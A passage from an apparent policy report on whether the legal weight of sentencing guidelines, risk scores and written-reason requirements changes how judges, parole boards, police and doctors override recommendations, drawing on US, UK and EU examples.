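In July 2025, ICE's acting director told staff that people who had entered the country without inspection must be detained until their cases ended, with no bond hearing. This applied no matter how long ago they had arrived, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026). The memo allowed release only through discretionary parole (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*). If ICE still uses the tool as Koulish and Evans described it, the tool recommends detention for anyone the agency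 classifies as subject to mandatory detention, whatever their risk ratings. The memo would then make those ratings irrelevant for a large group of people without any change to the scoring.

More than 300 judges had rejected the policy by February 2026, according to the same letter. In April, the federal appeals court that covers New York also rejected it, calling it the "broadest mass-detention-without-bond mandate in our Nation's history" (Montova-Galvez, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*). The Supreme Court may soon make the final decision (Villagran, 2026, *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants*). If it rules against ICE, officers will again have to decide whether to release many of the people the policy covers. There seems to be no public record of which version of the tool they would use or whether it could recommend release.

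## Sentencing recommendations that gained or lost legal weight

Since 1987, federal judges in the United States have received a calculated recommendation when sentencing people. In 2003 Congress made it harder for judges to depart from this recommendation, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made it advisory. Both changes left the calculation mostly as it was, so they offer evidence about how a recommendation's legal weight affects sentencing.

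### How sentencing guidelines produce a range

The recommendation comes from the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, a manual that the Sentencing Commission writes. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2013) describes the calculation. The judge starts with the offense's base level on a 43-level scale, such as 4 for trespass or 32 for kidnapping, and adjusts it for facts such as the use of a gun or the defendant's acceptance of responsibility. The judge then adds up points for earlier sentences, such as three for each prison term of more than thirteen months, and the total puts the defendant in one of six criminal history categories.

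The offense level and criminal history category together give a range of months in prison. Someone at level 32 in the lowest history category has a range of 121 to 151 months. Ranges are narrow because the top can exceed the bottom by no more than 25 percent or six months, whichever is greater.

This range reflects how much punishment the Commission thinks a crime and a criminal record deserve. It is not a risk score, because it does not estimate the probability of any future behavior. The two overlap because a criminal record helps predict rearrest, but a first offender who is very unlikely to commit another crime can still have a range of ten years or more. Judges who depart from a guideline range usually think the punishment is wrong, whereas they may depart from a risk-based recommendation because they disagree with the prediction.

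The comparison is still useful because the judge faces the same kind of choice. Somebody else has calculated an answer, and the judge can adopt it or depart from it and take on whatever burden the law attaches to departing.

### Mistakes in Maryland's worksheets

Agreement between recommendations and sentences doesn't show that judges follow the recommendations, because a judge who imposes the recommended five years might have chosen five years without any guidelines. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) avoids this problem by studying arithmetic mistakes in Maryland's circuit courts, where the guidelines are advisory. Court professionals there fill in a worksheet for each case, and their mistakes sometimes produce a recommended sentence that doesn't match the facts.

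Suppose the facts of two cases both call for a four-year sentence, but an error on one worksheet lowers that recommendation to three years. The two defendants should get the same sentence on average if judges ignore recommendations, and sentences a year apart if judges follow them completely.

The study's 2011 working paper found mistakes in about 10 percent of worksheets. In drug cases, the direct effect of a recommendation was about half as large as the overall correlation between recommendations and sentences, so about half of that correlation reflected agreement that would have existed anyway. The paper found no direct effect in property cases, perhaps because judges see so many of them that they already know what sentence they want.

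In violent cases, judges readily followed mistaken recommendations that were too low but discounted those that were too high. This is surprising if judges fear being blamed for leniency, unless the low recommendation itself protects them from blame. Judges may also have found the correct recommendations too harsh and welcomed a lower number. Some of the low "mistakes" may instead have been concessions from a plea bargain, which a judge would have accepted for that reason. Bushway and colleagues treat the mistakes as human error unrelated to what the judge wanted, and the asymmetry depends on that being true of both low and high mistakes.

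The guidelines had only a small net effect on time served because parole boards counteracted their remaining influence. Similarly, Kentucky's 2011 law changed judges' orders far more than it changed who left jail.

### The Feeney Amendment of 2003

Federal judges had much less freedom than Maryland's. Before 2005, they had to sentence within the guideline range unless a case had some feature that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered. The Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World* notes that courts treated this as an extremely high burden of justification. In 1996, however, the Supreme Court held in *Koon v. United States* that appeals courts must defer to the trial judge when reviewing a departure from the range.

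Stith (2008) gives the share of federal sentences that fell below the range for reasons other than the defendant's cooperation with prosecutors.

| Fiscal year | Share below the range | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 5.8% | Binding guidelines |
| 1995 | 8.4% | Binding guidelines |
| 2001 | 18.3% | Binding, with deferential review since 1996 |
| 2002 | 16.8% | The same |
| 2003 and 2004 | about 13% | Feeney Amendment, from April 30, 2003 |
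| First year after *Booker* | 21.8% | Advisory |
| 2007 | 23.2% | Advisory |

The rise in departures began before *Koon*, and prosecutors caused much of it. The Commission later found that the government had agreed to about 40 percent of the departures in 2001, many of them in a program to process immigration cases quickly. Excluding the departures the government had agreed to, the rate was about 11 percent. Supporters of a crackdown still blamed *Koon* for the rise. The Congressional Research Service's *The PROTECT (Amber Alert) Act and the Sentencing Guidelines* contains a version of their argument, that after *Koon* judges who disliked the guidelines could avoid them and the government could rarely appeal effectively.

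Congress responded with the Feeney Amendment, part of a 2003 law on crimes against children. It required judges to state specific written reasons for a departure and appeal courts to review departures afresh instead of deferring to the sentencing judge.

*Judicial Discretion and Sentencing Behavior* (Freeborn and Hartmann, 2009) estimates the effect of the Feeney Amendment using all federal sentences between 1999 and 2004, adjusting for the type of offense, the district, and the defendant's criminal history and demographics. It finds that the amendment reduced the probability of a downward departure by 5 percent and lengthened prison sentences by two months.

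If "5 percent" means 5 percentage points, it is close to the fall between 2001 and 2003 shown in the table. The loss of departures alone could then add two months to the average sentence only if each lost departure would have shortened a sentence by 40 months (2 divided by 0.05). That would be a very large departure, given that the average federal prison sentence was around 50 months in the early years of the guidelines. If "5 percent" means a twentieth of all downward departures, each lost departure would have had to shorten a sentence by more than 100 months. Sentences probably also rose for other reasons, such as judges making smaller departures or prosecutors bringing harsher charges.

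The estimate compares sentences before and after the amendment, without a comparison group of federal cases that the amendment did not affect. Departures had already started to fall in 2002, so the amendment may have caused only part of the later drop.

### Why nobody can tell which part of the amendment worked

The amendment made other changes besides requiring written reasons and fresh review. According to Stith, it also gave prosecutors more control over some reductions and barred the U.S. Sentencing Commission from creating new grounds for departure for two years. It ordered the Commission to rewrite the guidelines so that downward departures were "substantially reduced", a phrase the Commission quotes from the law. The calculation therefore changed somewhat, and some departures disappeared because the rules no longer allowed them.

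Another provision required the Justice Department to report each departure to Congress within fifteen days, naming the judge, unless the department adopted strict policies of its own. Attorney General John Ashcroft issued such policies that July. They required prosecutors to report unfavorable sentences to Washington, where officials, rather than the local office, would decide whether to seek an appeal.

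Judges also had reason to worry about Congress before the law passed. James Rosenbaum, a federal judge in Minnesota, testified in May 2002 that drug sentences under the guidelines were too severe. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee threatened for months to investigate him, and the committee threatened to subpoena records of his sentencing decisions. Other judges who read about this might have departed from the guidelines less often even if the law had not required written reasons or changed appeals.

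Fresh review probably did little by itself to raise a judge's risk of reversal, because the government rarely appealed and usually won when it did, even under the deferential standard. In 2000, it appealed 13 of the nearly 10,000 downward departures that didn't involve cooperation, or about one in 750. The risk could rise much only if the government appealed more often. Fresh review would make weaker appeals worth bringing, and reports to Washington would help officials find them, so the two provisions may have worked only in combination.

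Judges may have feared appeals even though the rate of appeals was low. They may have departed mainly when they knew that neither side would object. Bibas, Schanzenbach and Tiller (2009) argue that the threat of reversal is a key component of guidelines, because it restrains judges before they decide.

*Do Standards of Review Matter* (Fischman and Schanzenbach, 2011) tested the effect of appellate review on sentencing across several changes in the standard of review. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more lenient than Republican appointees, and the gap was larger when appeal courts deferred to trial judges. This pattern is better evidence that review affects sentencing than the fall in departures after 2003, because a change that made all judges equally harsher would not produce it. But publicity and reports to Washington would also put the most pressure on lenient judges, so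 Fischman and Schanzenbach can't completely separate the effects of these pressures from the effect of review.

Judges appointed before the guidelines existed were also more likely to depart, and the gap between them and later appointees did not change significantly with the standard of review. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that review constrains judges more when they respect the underlying rules. If so, the same form or appeal could burden some judges much more than others.

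### What happened when the guidelines became advisory

In January 2005, in *United States v. Booker*, the Supreme Court held that the binding federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges, rather than juries, were finding facts that raised the sentence, such as the amount of drugs involved. To fix this, the Court made the guidelines advisory and ended de novo review of departures by appeals courts. Judges still have to calculate the range and consider it.

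Three decisions in 2007 clarified how little weight the guidelines still had. *Rita* allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range was reasonable, but *Gall* barred them from presuming that a sentence outside it was unreasonable. *Kimbrough* allowed judges to depart from the range because they disagreed with the Commission's policy. A sentence within the range was therefore still slightly easier to defend on appeal.

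The share of below-range sentences rose from about 13 percent to 21.8 percent, a large and quick enough increase that *Booker* almost certainly caused much of it. But the comparison is unadjusted, includes sentences that prosecutors supported, and doesn't show how much shorter the sentences became.

The evidence on differences between judges is better. Yang matched judges to more than 600,000 defendants sentenced from 2000 to 2009, and relied on the random assignment of cases in many federal courthouses. If two judges in the same courthouse receive similar cases and one gives much longer sentences, the difference must come from what happens after the cases reach them. Before *Booker*, a defendant whose judge was one standard deviation harsher than average (harsher than about five in six judges, if their severity follows a bell curve) got 2.6 months more than with an average judge. After *Gall*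 and *Kimbrough*, the difference was 5.3 months.

Random assignment makes the judges comparable only within each period, so part of the growth could have come from changes in the kinds of cases or in the judges themselves. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under binding guidelines, departed more often than their colleagues. Judges trained under the binding guidelines seem to have kept using them partly from habit, so some of the ruling's effect came later, as new judges arrived, and a study of only the first year would have missed it.

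Prosecutors also contributed to the differences between judges. When Yang excluded cases with a mandatory minimum sentence, which a judge usually can't go below, those differences shrank by almost half. Prosecutors can add charges that carry a mandatory minimum after they know who the judge is, so part of what looks like a difference between judges is prosecutors treating cases differently depending on the judge. The published version of the study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang 2014), uses a smaller sample of almost 400,000 defendants, so its exact figures may differ from the draft's.

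An earlier study by Ryan Scott, which Yang cites, covers only ten judges in Boston but shows how differently judges can respond to the discretion *Booker* gave them. Some sentenced below the range in about 16 percent of cases both before and after *Booker*, while others went as high as 53 percent. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average gap between lenient and harsh judges was more than two years.

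### Disputes about what the guidelines had achieved

The evidence that binding guidelines brought judges' sentences closer together is weak. Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 4.9 months just before the guidelines to 3.9 months in the years after. Because sentences became much longer over the same period, the relative fall was larger, from 17 to 11 percent of the average sentence. But Congress had introduced mandatory minimums for drug crimes at about the same time, and these could account for some or all of the convergence. Lacasse and Payne found that the identity of the judge mattered more under the guidelines than before them.

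Official compliance figures miss some departures from the guidelines, because lawyers could depart from them without anyone recording it. If a prosecutor agreed not to mention a gun, the judge calculated a lower range and then sentenced within it. An early study cited by Stith, based on interviews with prosecutors, found that they failed to apply the guidelines fully in about a third of cases. In a survey of probation officers, only 20 percent thought that the facts agreed by prosecution and defense were accurate more than 80 percent of the time. When a rule makes overrides difficult, people can change what goes into the calculation instead. Freeborn and Hartmann looked for this among judges after the Feeney Amendment and found no sign of it, but their data would not show facts that prosecutors never disclosed.

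Researchers disagree most about *Booker*'s effect on racial disparity. The Sentencing Commission reported larger racial gaps in sentences after the ruling, while Ulmer and colleagues found no significant change in the gap in sentence length. Starr and Rehavi, in the American Judges Association's *The Effects of United States v. Booker* (2013), object that most studies start at sentencing and so miss disparities in charging and plea bargaining. They followed cases from arrest onward and looked for a sudden change at the time of the ruling, which helps separate its effect from existing trends. They found no evidence that *Booker* increased racial disparity. Their design is stronger for measuring an immediate effect but less suited to detecting a slow change as new judges replace old ones.

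Even guidelines without binding force may reduce differences between judges. *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines* links the introduction of both kinds in the states to shorter sentences and smaller differences between judges and between racial groups. In a 2010 survey of federal trial judges, 75 percent thought the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the binding one. Justice Breyer, who wrote the part of *Booker* that made the guidelines advisory, expected Congress to design a replacement, but it never did, according to *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History*.

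### Virginia's advisory risk score

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score statewide for sentencing people convicted of drug, fraud and theft felonies. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of prison-bound nonviolent offenders out of prison. If someone whose guideline range calls for jail or prison scores low enough, the worksheet recommends diversion to an alternative such as probation or treatment.

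Virginia judges can reject a worksheet's recommendation of diversion without giving a written reason. They have to give one when they sentence outside the ordinary guidelines, but when the worksheet recommends diversion, the state counts both diversion and the ordinary prison term as following the guidelines.

In Stevenson and Doleac's study, judges using this tool overrode 57 percent of its recommendations for diversion and 27 percent of those against it. They therefore diverted 43 percent of the people it recommended for diversion and 27 percent of the others. Judges would probably have diverted people with low scores more often than others even without the tool, because those people tend to have short criminal records, so the difference of 16 percentage points does not measure the effect of the recommendation.

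Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, in *Judging Risk* (2020), found that use of Virginia's risk assessment tool varied widely among judges and courts. Most judges accepted that the risk of reoffending should affect a sentence, but many thought their areas had too few alternatives to prison. Some judges may therefore have overridden recommendations because no suitable treatment program was available, rather than because they disagreed with the prediction.

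### Should a risk score be presumptive at sentencing?

Garrett and Monahan argue that risk assessments should be presumptive, so that a judge who departs from the recommendation has to justify it. If judges are free to ignore a score, whether a low-risk person goes to prison depends heavily on who the judge is, and the state gets little from a tool it has paid to develop. The federal record gives this argument some support, because sentences varied more from judge to judge after the federal guidelines stopped being binding.

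One objection to a presumption is that sentences have purposes other than preventing crime. Virginia's tool counts youth against a defendant because young people reoffend more often, while many judges consider the young less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often went easier on young defendants than their scores suggested. Under a presumption that applied in both directions, a judge would have to justify treating youth as a reason for mercy. A presumption that applied only to diversion for low scorers would not require that justification.

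A presumption limited to diversion would also be legally safer. *Booker* struck down binding rules under which facts that no jury had found could raise a sentence. A binding presumption of prison for high scorers might have the same problem if the score used such facts, but a presumption that can only lower a sentence probably would not.

Extra legal weight also makes mistakes in the score more harmful. Maryland's judges partly followed wrong recommendations even when these were only advisory, and they presumably would have followed more of them if departing had required a justification. A presumption may also have little effect in places that lack treatment programs, because judges there have a good reason to depart in almost every case.

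Finally, someone has to enforce the requirement to justify departures. Federal prosecutors almost never appealed lenient sentences, while a defendant sent to prison against a presumption of diversion would have a much stronger motive to appeal. But most defendants plead guilty, and one study that Stith cites found that nearly two thirds of federal plea agreements included a waiver of the right to appeal. If Virginia's prosecutors demanded similar waivers, many unjustified departures would never reach an appeals court.

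## Whether having to give written reasons reduces overrides

In 2003 Congress required federal judges to give specific written reasons for sentencing departures, but it changed so much else at the same time that nobody can isolate the effect of this requirement. Parole boards in New York and Michigan and judges in New Jersey also have to explain some decisions that go against a score or guideline. The clearest measurements come from police officers and doctors who were newly required to justify a particular decision in writing, though they weren't using risk scores.

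### Three ways a written reason can deter

A written reason takes time to produce, may make the official think again, and leaves a record that someone else may read. An official who wants to override will go ahead if

*value of the override to the official > time cost + (chance someone reads the reason × chance the reader objects × penalty)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the time spent writing a reason counts as 1, the penalty for a reason a reader objects to is 40, and one reason in ten is read. If 5 percent of readers would object to the reason, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.2, and the official overrides whenever that is worth more than 1.2. If half of readers would object, the expected penalty is 2, and the override has to be worth more than 3.

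Writing reasons takes time, so officials drop the overrides they care least about, whether those are right or wrong. If they expect someone to read the reasons, they also drop overrides that are hard to defend. Many of those are bad decisions, but a judge who correctly senses that a defendant is lying may also struggle to explain why in writing.

Having to write down reasons makes officials take a second look at an override, and an official who can't think of a good reason may conclude that the recommendation was right after all. This should prevent mistaken overrides even if nobody reads the form, but it should have little effect on officials who had already thought hard about the case.

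The time it takes to write reasons should discourage overrides most on busy days, and hardly at all once the official has a sentence ready to paste. The written record should discourage them more when someone new will read it, even if the amount of writing stays the same. Both effects should end if the requirement does, but officials who got used to taking a second look at their decisions might keep doing so.

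### New York's parole denials

The New York State Board of Parole's *Parole release decision-making* requires the board to use a person's risk and needs scores as a guide. Since September 27, 2017, if the board departs from the scores to deny release, it has had to name the scale it departed from and give "an individualized reason". It doesn't have to give such a reason when it releases someone against the scores.

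Having to explain departures from a risk score in writing adds little work for New York's parole commissioners. New York State Board of Parole's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 9 § 8002.3* (2017) already requires a detailed written explanation, within two weeks, for everyone the board turns down. When commissioners depart from the score, they only have to add the name of the scale they disagree with and their reason.

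Commissioners may also be able to avoid giving the additional written reasons. The tool scores people on separate scales, such as history of violence and risk of absconding, and the rule attaches no recommendation to the scores. The rule also tells the board to consider how serious the crime was. If commissioners accept that someone is low risk but deny release because of the crime, they have arguably not departed from any scale.

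*Freedom Delayed, Justice Denied* (NYU Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law, 2025) reports the number of board hearings and releases by race. The overall rates in this table come from adding those numbers across groups.

| Year | Hearings | Released, all | Released, white people | Released, people of color |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6,369 | 24% | 28% | 22% |
| 2017 | 11,142 | 30% | 35% | 28% |
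| 2018 | 9,884 | 42% | 47% | 40% |
| 2019 | 9,593 | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| 2020 | 6,789 | 41% | 47% | 37% |
| 2021 | 6,289 | 36% | 39% | 35% |
| 2022 | 5,838 | 33% | 40% | 30% |
| 2023 | 6,573 | 38% | 48% | 34% |
| 2024 | 7,037 | 40% | 49% | 35% |

The release rate rose by 12 points in the first full year of the rule. But this is a raw trend, and new commissioners joined the board at about the same time. Bolts' *Vacancies and Zombie Commissioners Leave Opening for Parole Reform in New York* attributes the rise to the new appointments, "along with minor regulatory changes". It reports a steeper rise in the monthly rate, from 30 percent of decided hearings in May 2017 to 54 percent a year later.

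The later years make it harder to credit the rule for the earlier rise in the release rate. By 2022 the rate had lost most of that gain, although the board still had to give reasons. It has since recovered, and the Vera Institute of Justice's *Trends in New York Parole Release Rates* reports 45 percent for October 2025. Most of these swings must have had another cause, such as changes in the board's members or in the people who came before it.

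Release rates also don't measure overrides, because the figures don't show how many of the people denied parole had low scores. A better test would compare denials among low scorers with denials among high scorers, before and after September 2017, but no published study seems to do this.

The gap between white people and people of color grew from 7 percentage points in 2017 to 14 in 2024, even though the board had a duty to give individual reasons. These rates don't account for differences in crimes, records or scores, so they can't show that the board treated similar people differently.

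New York legislators have proposed stronger versions of the rule. *Senate Bill S743*, from 2019, would have made the assessment presumptive evidence of a person's risk of reoffending. *A. 2448*, from 2025, would let courts review the board's reasons for overriding the assessment and bar overrides based solely on the original crime.

### Michigan's list of permitted reasons

Michigan's parole guidelines put each prisoner in a group with a high, average or low probability of parole. According to the ACLU of Michigan, the score that determines the group combines a statistical estimate of risk with the person's sentence, record, conduct in prison and housing plans. This makes it closer to a recommendation than to a pure risk score.

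A 1992 Michigan law allowed the parole board to deny parole to someone in the high group, or grant it to someone in the low group, only for "substantial and compelling reasons stated in writing" (Michigan Supreme Court, 2023). Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 339* (2018), in effect since December 12, 2018, kept this requirement for both denials and grants and added the word "objective".

The larger change was a closed list of acceptable reasons, which applies only when the board denies parole to someone in the high group. The Michigan Legislature's *Objective, Evidence-Based Parole* (2018) notes that the list doesn't cover people serving life sentences. Safe & Just Michigan (2018), a group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, counts 11 permitted reasons. The ACLU of Michigan complained that under the old law the board could keep someone in prison because the person "lacks empathy",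 without giving evidence.

Michigan could therefore have tested whether narrowing the acceptable reasons reduces overrides when officials already have to give written reasons. A closed list should reduce overrides mainly by making weak reasons much easier for a reader of the record to reject. But WKAR's *Parole Rules Codified For Inmates With Low Risk To Re-Offend* (2018) reported that the board had already been following the guidelines that the law put into statute. If the board changed its habits before the law changed, a comparison of decisions before and after December 2018 would miss much of the effect. There also seem to be no published figures on how often the board departed from the guidelines in either period.

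### New Jersey's missing baseline

New Jersey judges must explain departures from the recommendations when they set the terms of release, whether their terms are stricter or more lenient. This duty began on January 1, 2017, when the state's new bail law took effect, according to the New Jersey Appellate Division. The same law introduced the recommendations, so there is no earlier statewide override rate to compare with later ones.

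The fall in New Jersey's jail population after the reform can't show whether requiring written reasons reduces overrides, because the law changed so much else at once. A comparison could show this if the state had given judges recommendations for a year before requiring explanations, or if some counties had started requiring explanations later than others.

### Street stops in New York City

The New York City police changed their rule suddenly, which makes the effect much easier to measure. Officers had long had to note the details of each street stop in their notebooks, but they didn't have to hand the notes in. On March 5, 2013, the chief of patrol ordered them to photocopy their written explanation for each stop and give it to a supervisor after every shift. Officers probably didn't expect the order, because lawyers suing the city over its stops had asked a court for a similar reform only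 the day before, after ten years of asking without success.

Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* examines records of nearly 3.2 million stops from 2008 to 2015. It concentrates on the roughly 830,000 in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon, because a search either finds a weapon or doesn't. Like Hausman's study of immigration detention, it uses a regression discontinuity around a date, so it assumes that nothing else relevant changed suddenly on March 5.

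| Stops for a suspected weapon | Change at the date of the order |
|---|---|
| Share that found a weapon (3.5% before) | 1 to 5 points higher |
| Number of stops per day | 31 to 121 fewer |
| Number per day that found a weapon | No significant change |

The ranges come from different ways of modeling the trend before and after the date. All eight estimates of the change in the hit rate (the share of stops that found a weapon) are statistically significant when Mummolo uses the full eight years. Some lose significance when he uses only the days closest to the order, but none is negative. Five of the eight estimates of the change in the number of stops are significant.

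Officers seem to have dropped the stops that were least likely to find anything. In the simplest model, they made 108 fewer stops a day. If they had dropped stops at random, they would have found almost four fewer weapons a day (3.5 percent of 108). Instead they found 0.4 more a day, with a standard error of 0.8. Some other models show a smaller fall in stops, and their margins of error are too wide to tell whether the dropped stops were the least likely to find anything.

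The order changed who would read the reasons much more than it changed the formal duty to write them, so the result best fits the record explanation. "They're really watching us now," one officer recalled thinking. Another believed that supervisors wanted a reason to penalize officers. But Mummolo interviewed only six officers, and they didn't all agree. The city's opponents in court also argued that many officers had never kept proper notes. If so, the order would have given those officers more to write as well as a new reader.

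It is less clear that the hit rate rose because officers had to give reasons. Mummolo points out that weapon stops had also fallen sharply in 2012 while the hit rate stayed about the same, so fewer stops didn't necessarily mean better ones. But *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* found that hit rates generally rose in 2020, when the pandemic and the protests after the killing of George Floyd led to far fewer stops. Officers may cut their least promising stops whenever stopping people becomes riskier or more troublesome, not only when they have to give written reasons.

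Officers could also have raised the hit rate on paper by not reporting stops that found nothing. To check this, Mummolo looked separately at uniformed officers, who would have more trouble hiding a stop because the person they stopped could identify them in a complaint. The results were nearly the same. He also found no sign that officers relabeled failed weapon stops as stops for some other crime.

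The study can't show what happens when such a requirement ends, because the order stayed in force. The hit rate remained high until the end of 2015, but by then the city had lost the court case and had a new police commissioner, so the order may not be the reason. Officers found fewer weapons in later years, and Mummolo can't rule out that this was a delayed effect of the order. Homicides didn't jump when the order took effect. He found no evidence that the order closed the racial gaps in the hit rate.

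### Antibiotics that needed a justification

The only randomized evidence comes from doctors. Guidelines recommend against prescribing antibiotics for flu or an ordinary cold, which they don't cure, so a doctor who prescribes them anyway is overriding a recommendation. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested three ways of discouraging this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomly assigned each practice to none, one or more of the three for 18 months. Every clinician also got some education about the guidelines.

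In the justification group, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses was prompted to write a reason, which went into the patient's record. If the clinician left the box empty, "no justification given" appeared in the record instead. No note was needed if the clinician canceled the order. Because leaving the box empty took almost no time, any effect probably came from clinicians thinking about what would appear in the record, or from the prompt making them reconsider the order.

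Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent of visits in the justification group and from 24.1 to 13.1 percent in the control group. More than half of the justification group's fall would therefore have happened anyway, perhaps because of the education or because clinicians knew that researchers were watching. By the difference-in-differences estimate, requiring a justification reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). If the justification group had only followed the control group's trend, it would have ended at about 12 percent, so the requirement removed more than half of the overrides that would have remained.

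A second group saw a prompt that suggested other treatments but asked for no reason. Prescribing fell by 5 points more than in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Requiring a written reason might reduce prescribing more than an interruption alone, but the estimates for the two prompts are too close together to show this.

An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that none of the interventions significantly affected prescribing for these illnesses. This is only weak evidence against the larger trial's result. The pilot was much smaller, with 3,099 visits in the intervention year, and prescribing fell from 24.7 to 5.2 percent across the whole pilot, which left little for any one prompt to reduce.

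Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the trial's clinicians for another 12 months and 7,489 visits after they no longer had to give reasons. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* gives the prescribing rates, which differ slightly from the trial's own final figures.

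| Group | When the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Within a year, the gap between the justification group and the control group shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) gives a confidence interval of 4.2 to 8.8 points for this 6.5-point loss, which is about four fifths of the original effect. If the prompts had taught clinicians to think again before prescribing, more of the effect should have lasted.

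The peer comparison group did better, although its members never had to give a reason. They received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the clinicians who had the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. A year after the emails stopped, they were still prescribing significantly less than the control group. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared from their screens, while the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their recipients' self-image.

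The trial covered only volunteers, who may have been unusually willing to change. A recent review of trials in children, *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, had similar results, with accountability and feedback reducing prescribing more consistently than stand-alone digital tools. A parole board might still respond less than these doctors did, because a commissioner who drops a planned denial risks being blamed for a new crime, which is worse than the annoyed patient a doctor risks by refusing antibiotics for a cold.

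### How the requirement loses its force

Decision-makers can satisfy a duty to give reasons with a stock phrase, which takes little work or thought. In Kentucky, judges could set aside the release presumption by saying something like "flight risk" on the phone. Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* describes New York's parole board denying people because of their original crime, telling them to come back in a year or two, and then denying them again for the same reason. The crime can't change between hearings, so the board can reuse the explanation indefinitely.

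New York requires reasons in "factually individualized and non-conclusory terms". Michigan instead standardizes the reasons in a list. That makes a bad reason easier to spot, but it also gives the board 11 phrases it knows are acceptable. Which approach works better probably depends on whether anyone checks the facts behind the reasons.

Often nobody reads the written reasons. The New York police had been auditing officers' notebooks since about 2008, but according to one of the officers Mummolo interviewed, a supervisor normally looked at an entry only after a complaint or before a court case. Officers had been required to write things down for years before stops changed suddenly in March 2013.

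Even people whose job is to review decisions may not read carefully. In a parole case published by the New York Courts, the parole system's appeals unit had upheld a denial partly because it thought the man's scores for history of violence and risk of absconding were "high", when both were "medium". The mistake came to light because the man took the case to court. In another case, a man told the court that the court had overlooked his argument that the board had broken the 2017 rule on explaining departures.

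In both cases, the person in prison had to enforce the rule. That works for a rule about denials, because someone who stays in prison has a strong motive to complain. It would work less well for a rule about releases, because the person released won't object. A prosecutor might object, as in the bail case from the New Jersey Courts, where the judge's missing explanation might have had no consequence if the State hadn't appealed.

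Officials can also avoid giving a reason by shifting the decision to a step that doesn't require one. A doctor who wants to prescribe an antibiotic without a prompt could record a diagnosis for which antibiotics are acceptable. This can't explain the whole fall in prescribing in the pilot trial, because the rate for all the respiratory illnesses combined also fell, from 38.7 to 24.2 percent. If doctors had only relabeled colds as sinus infections, the combined rate would have stayed the same.

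Police officers could similarly question someone without recording a stop. The Legal Defense Fund's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* explains that the department calls some of its investigative conversations "encounters" rather than stops because the person is legally free to leave. Nothing shows that officers questioned more people this way after March 2013, but Mummolo's data contain only recorded stops, so his tests might not detect such a change.

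In Michigan, the parole board must give a reason from the permitted list when it denies parole to someone whose guideline score is in the high group, but not when it denies someone in the average group. A small change in how staff score a prisoner's conduct or housing plan could therefore remove the requirement without an override.

### Reasons required on only one side

New York's parole rule makes it harder to deny parole but no harder to grant it. Michigan requires written reasons for departures in either direction but restricts the permitted reasons only for denials. These choices are easy to defend if the legislature or board thinks officials deny parole too often, because a burden on both kinds of departure could also prevent some releases.

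The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases officials should act on and how. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials who reject a recommendation have to write an explanation, while those who accept it only have to click a button and confirm that other systems are up to date. This came from the department's training manuals, which the campaign group Privacy International had obtained through a freedom of information request. The Home Office replied that a human remains responsible for every decision.

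Officials have to give written reasons for rejecting the software's recommendation but not for accepting it, whether the rejection helps or harms the migrant. Whether this favors enforcement depends on how often the software recommends enforcement, as it did with ICE's tool in the United States.

The manuals don't show that having to give written reasons leads British officials to accept recommendations they would otherwise reject. There seem to be no public figures on how often officials reject recommendations, or on whether that rate changed when the requirement began. The trial with doctors suggests that the effect could be large if officials expect someone to read the explanation, and smaller if they can type the same few words each time.

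The Home Office could balance the burden by requiring an explanation for every decision, but this would take more time and might produce more stock phrases. Requiring explanations for only a random sample of acceptances would take much less time, and officials would still have to be ready to defend agreeing with the software as well as disagreeing. Supervisors could also compare the explanations for acceptances and overrides to see how carefully officials read the cases where they agreed with the software.

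### The power to override under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include some tools for policing, migration and the courts, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

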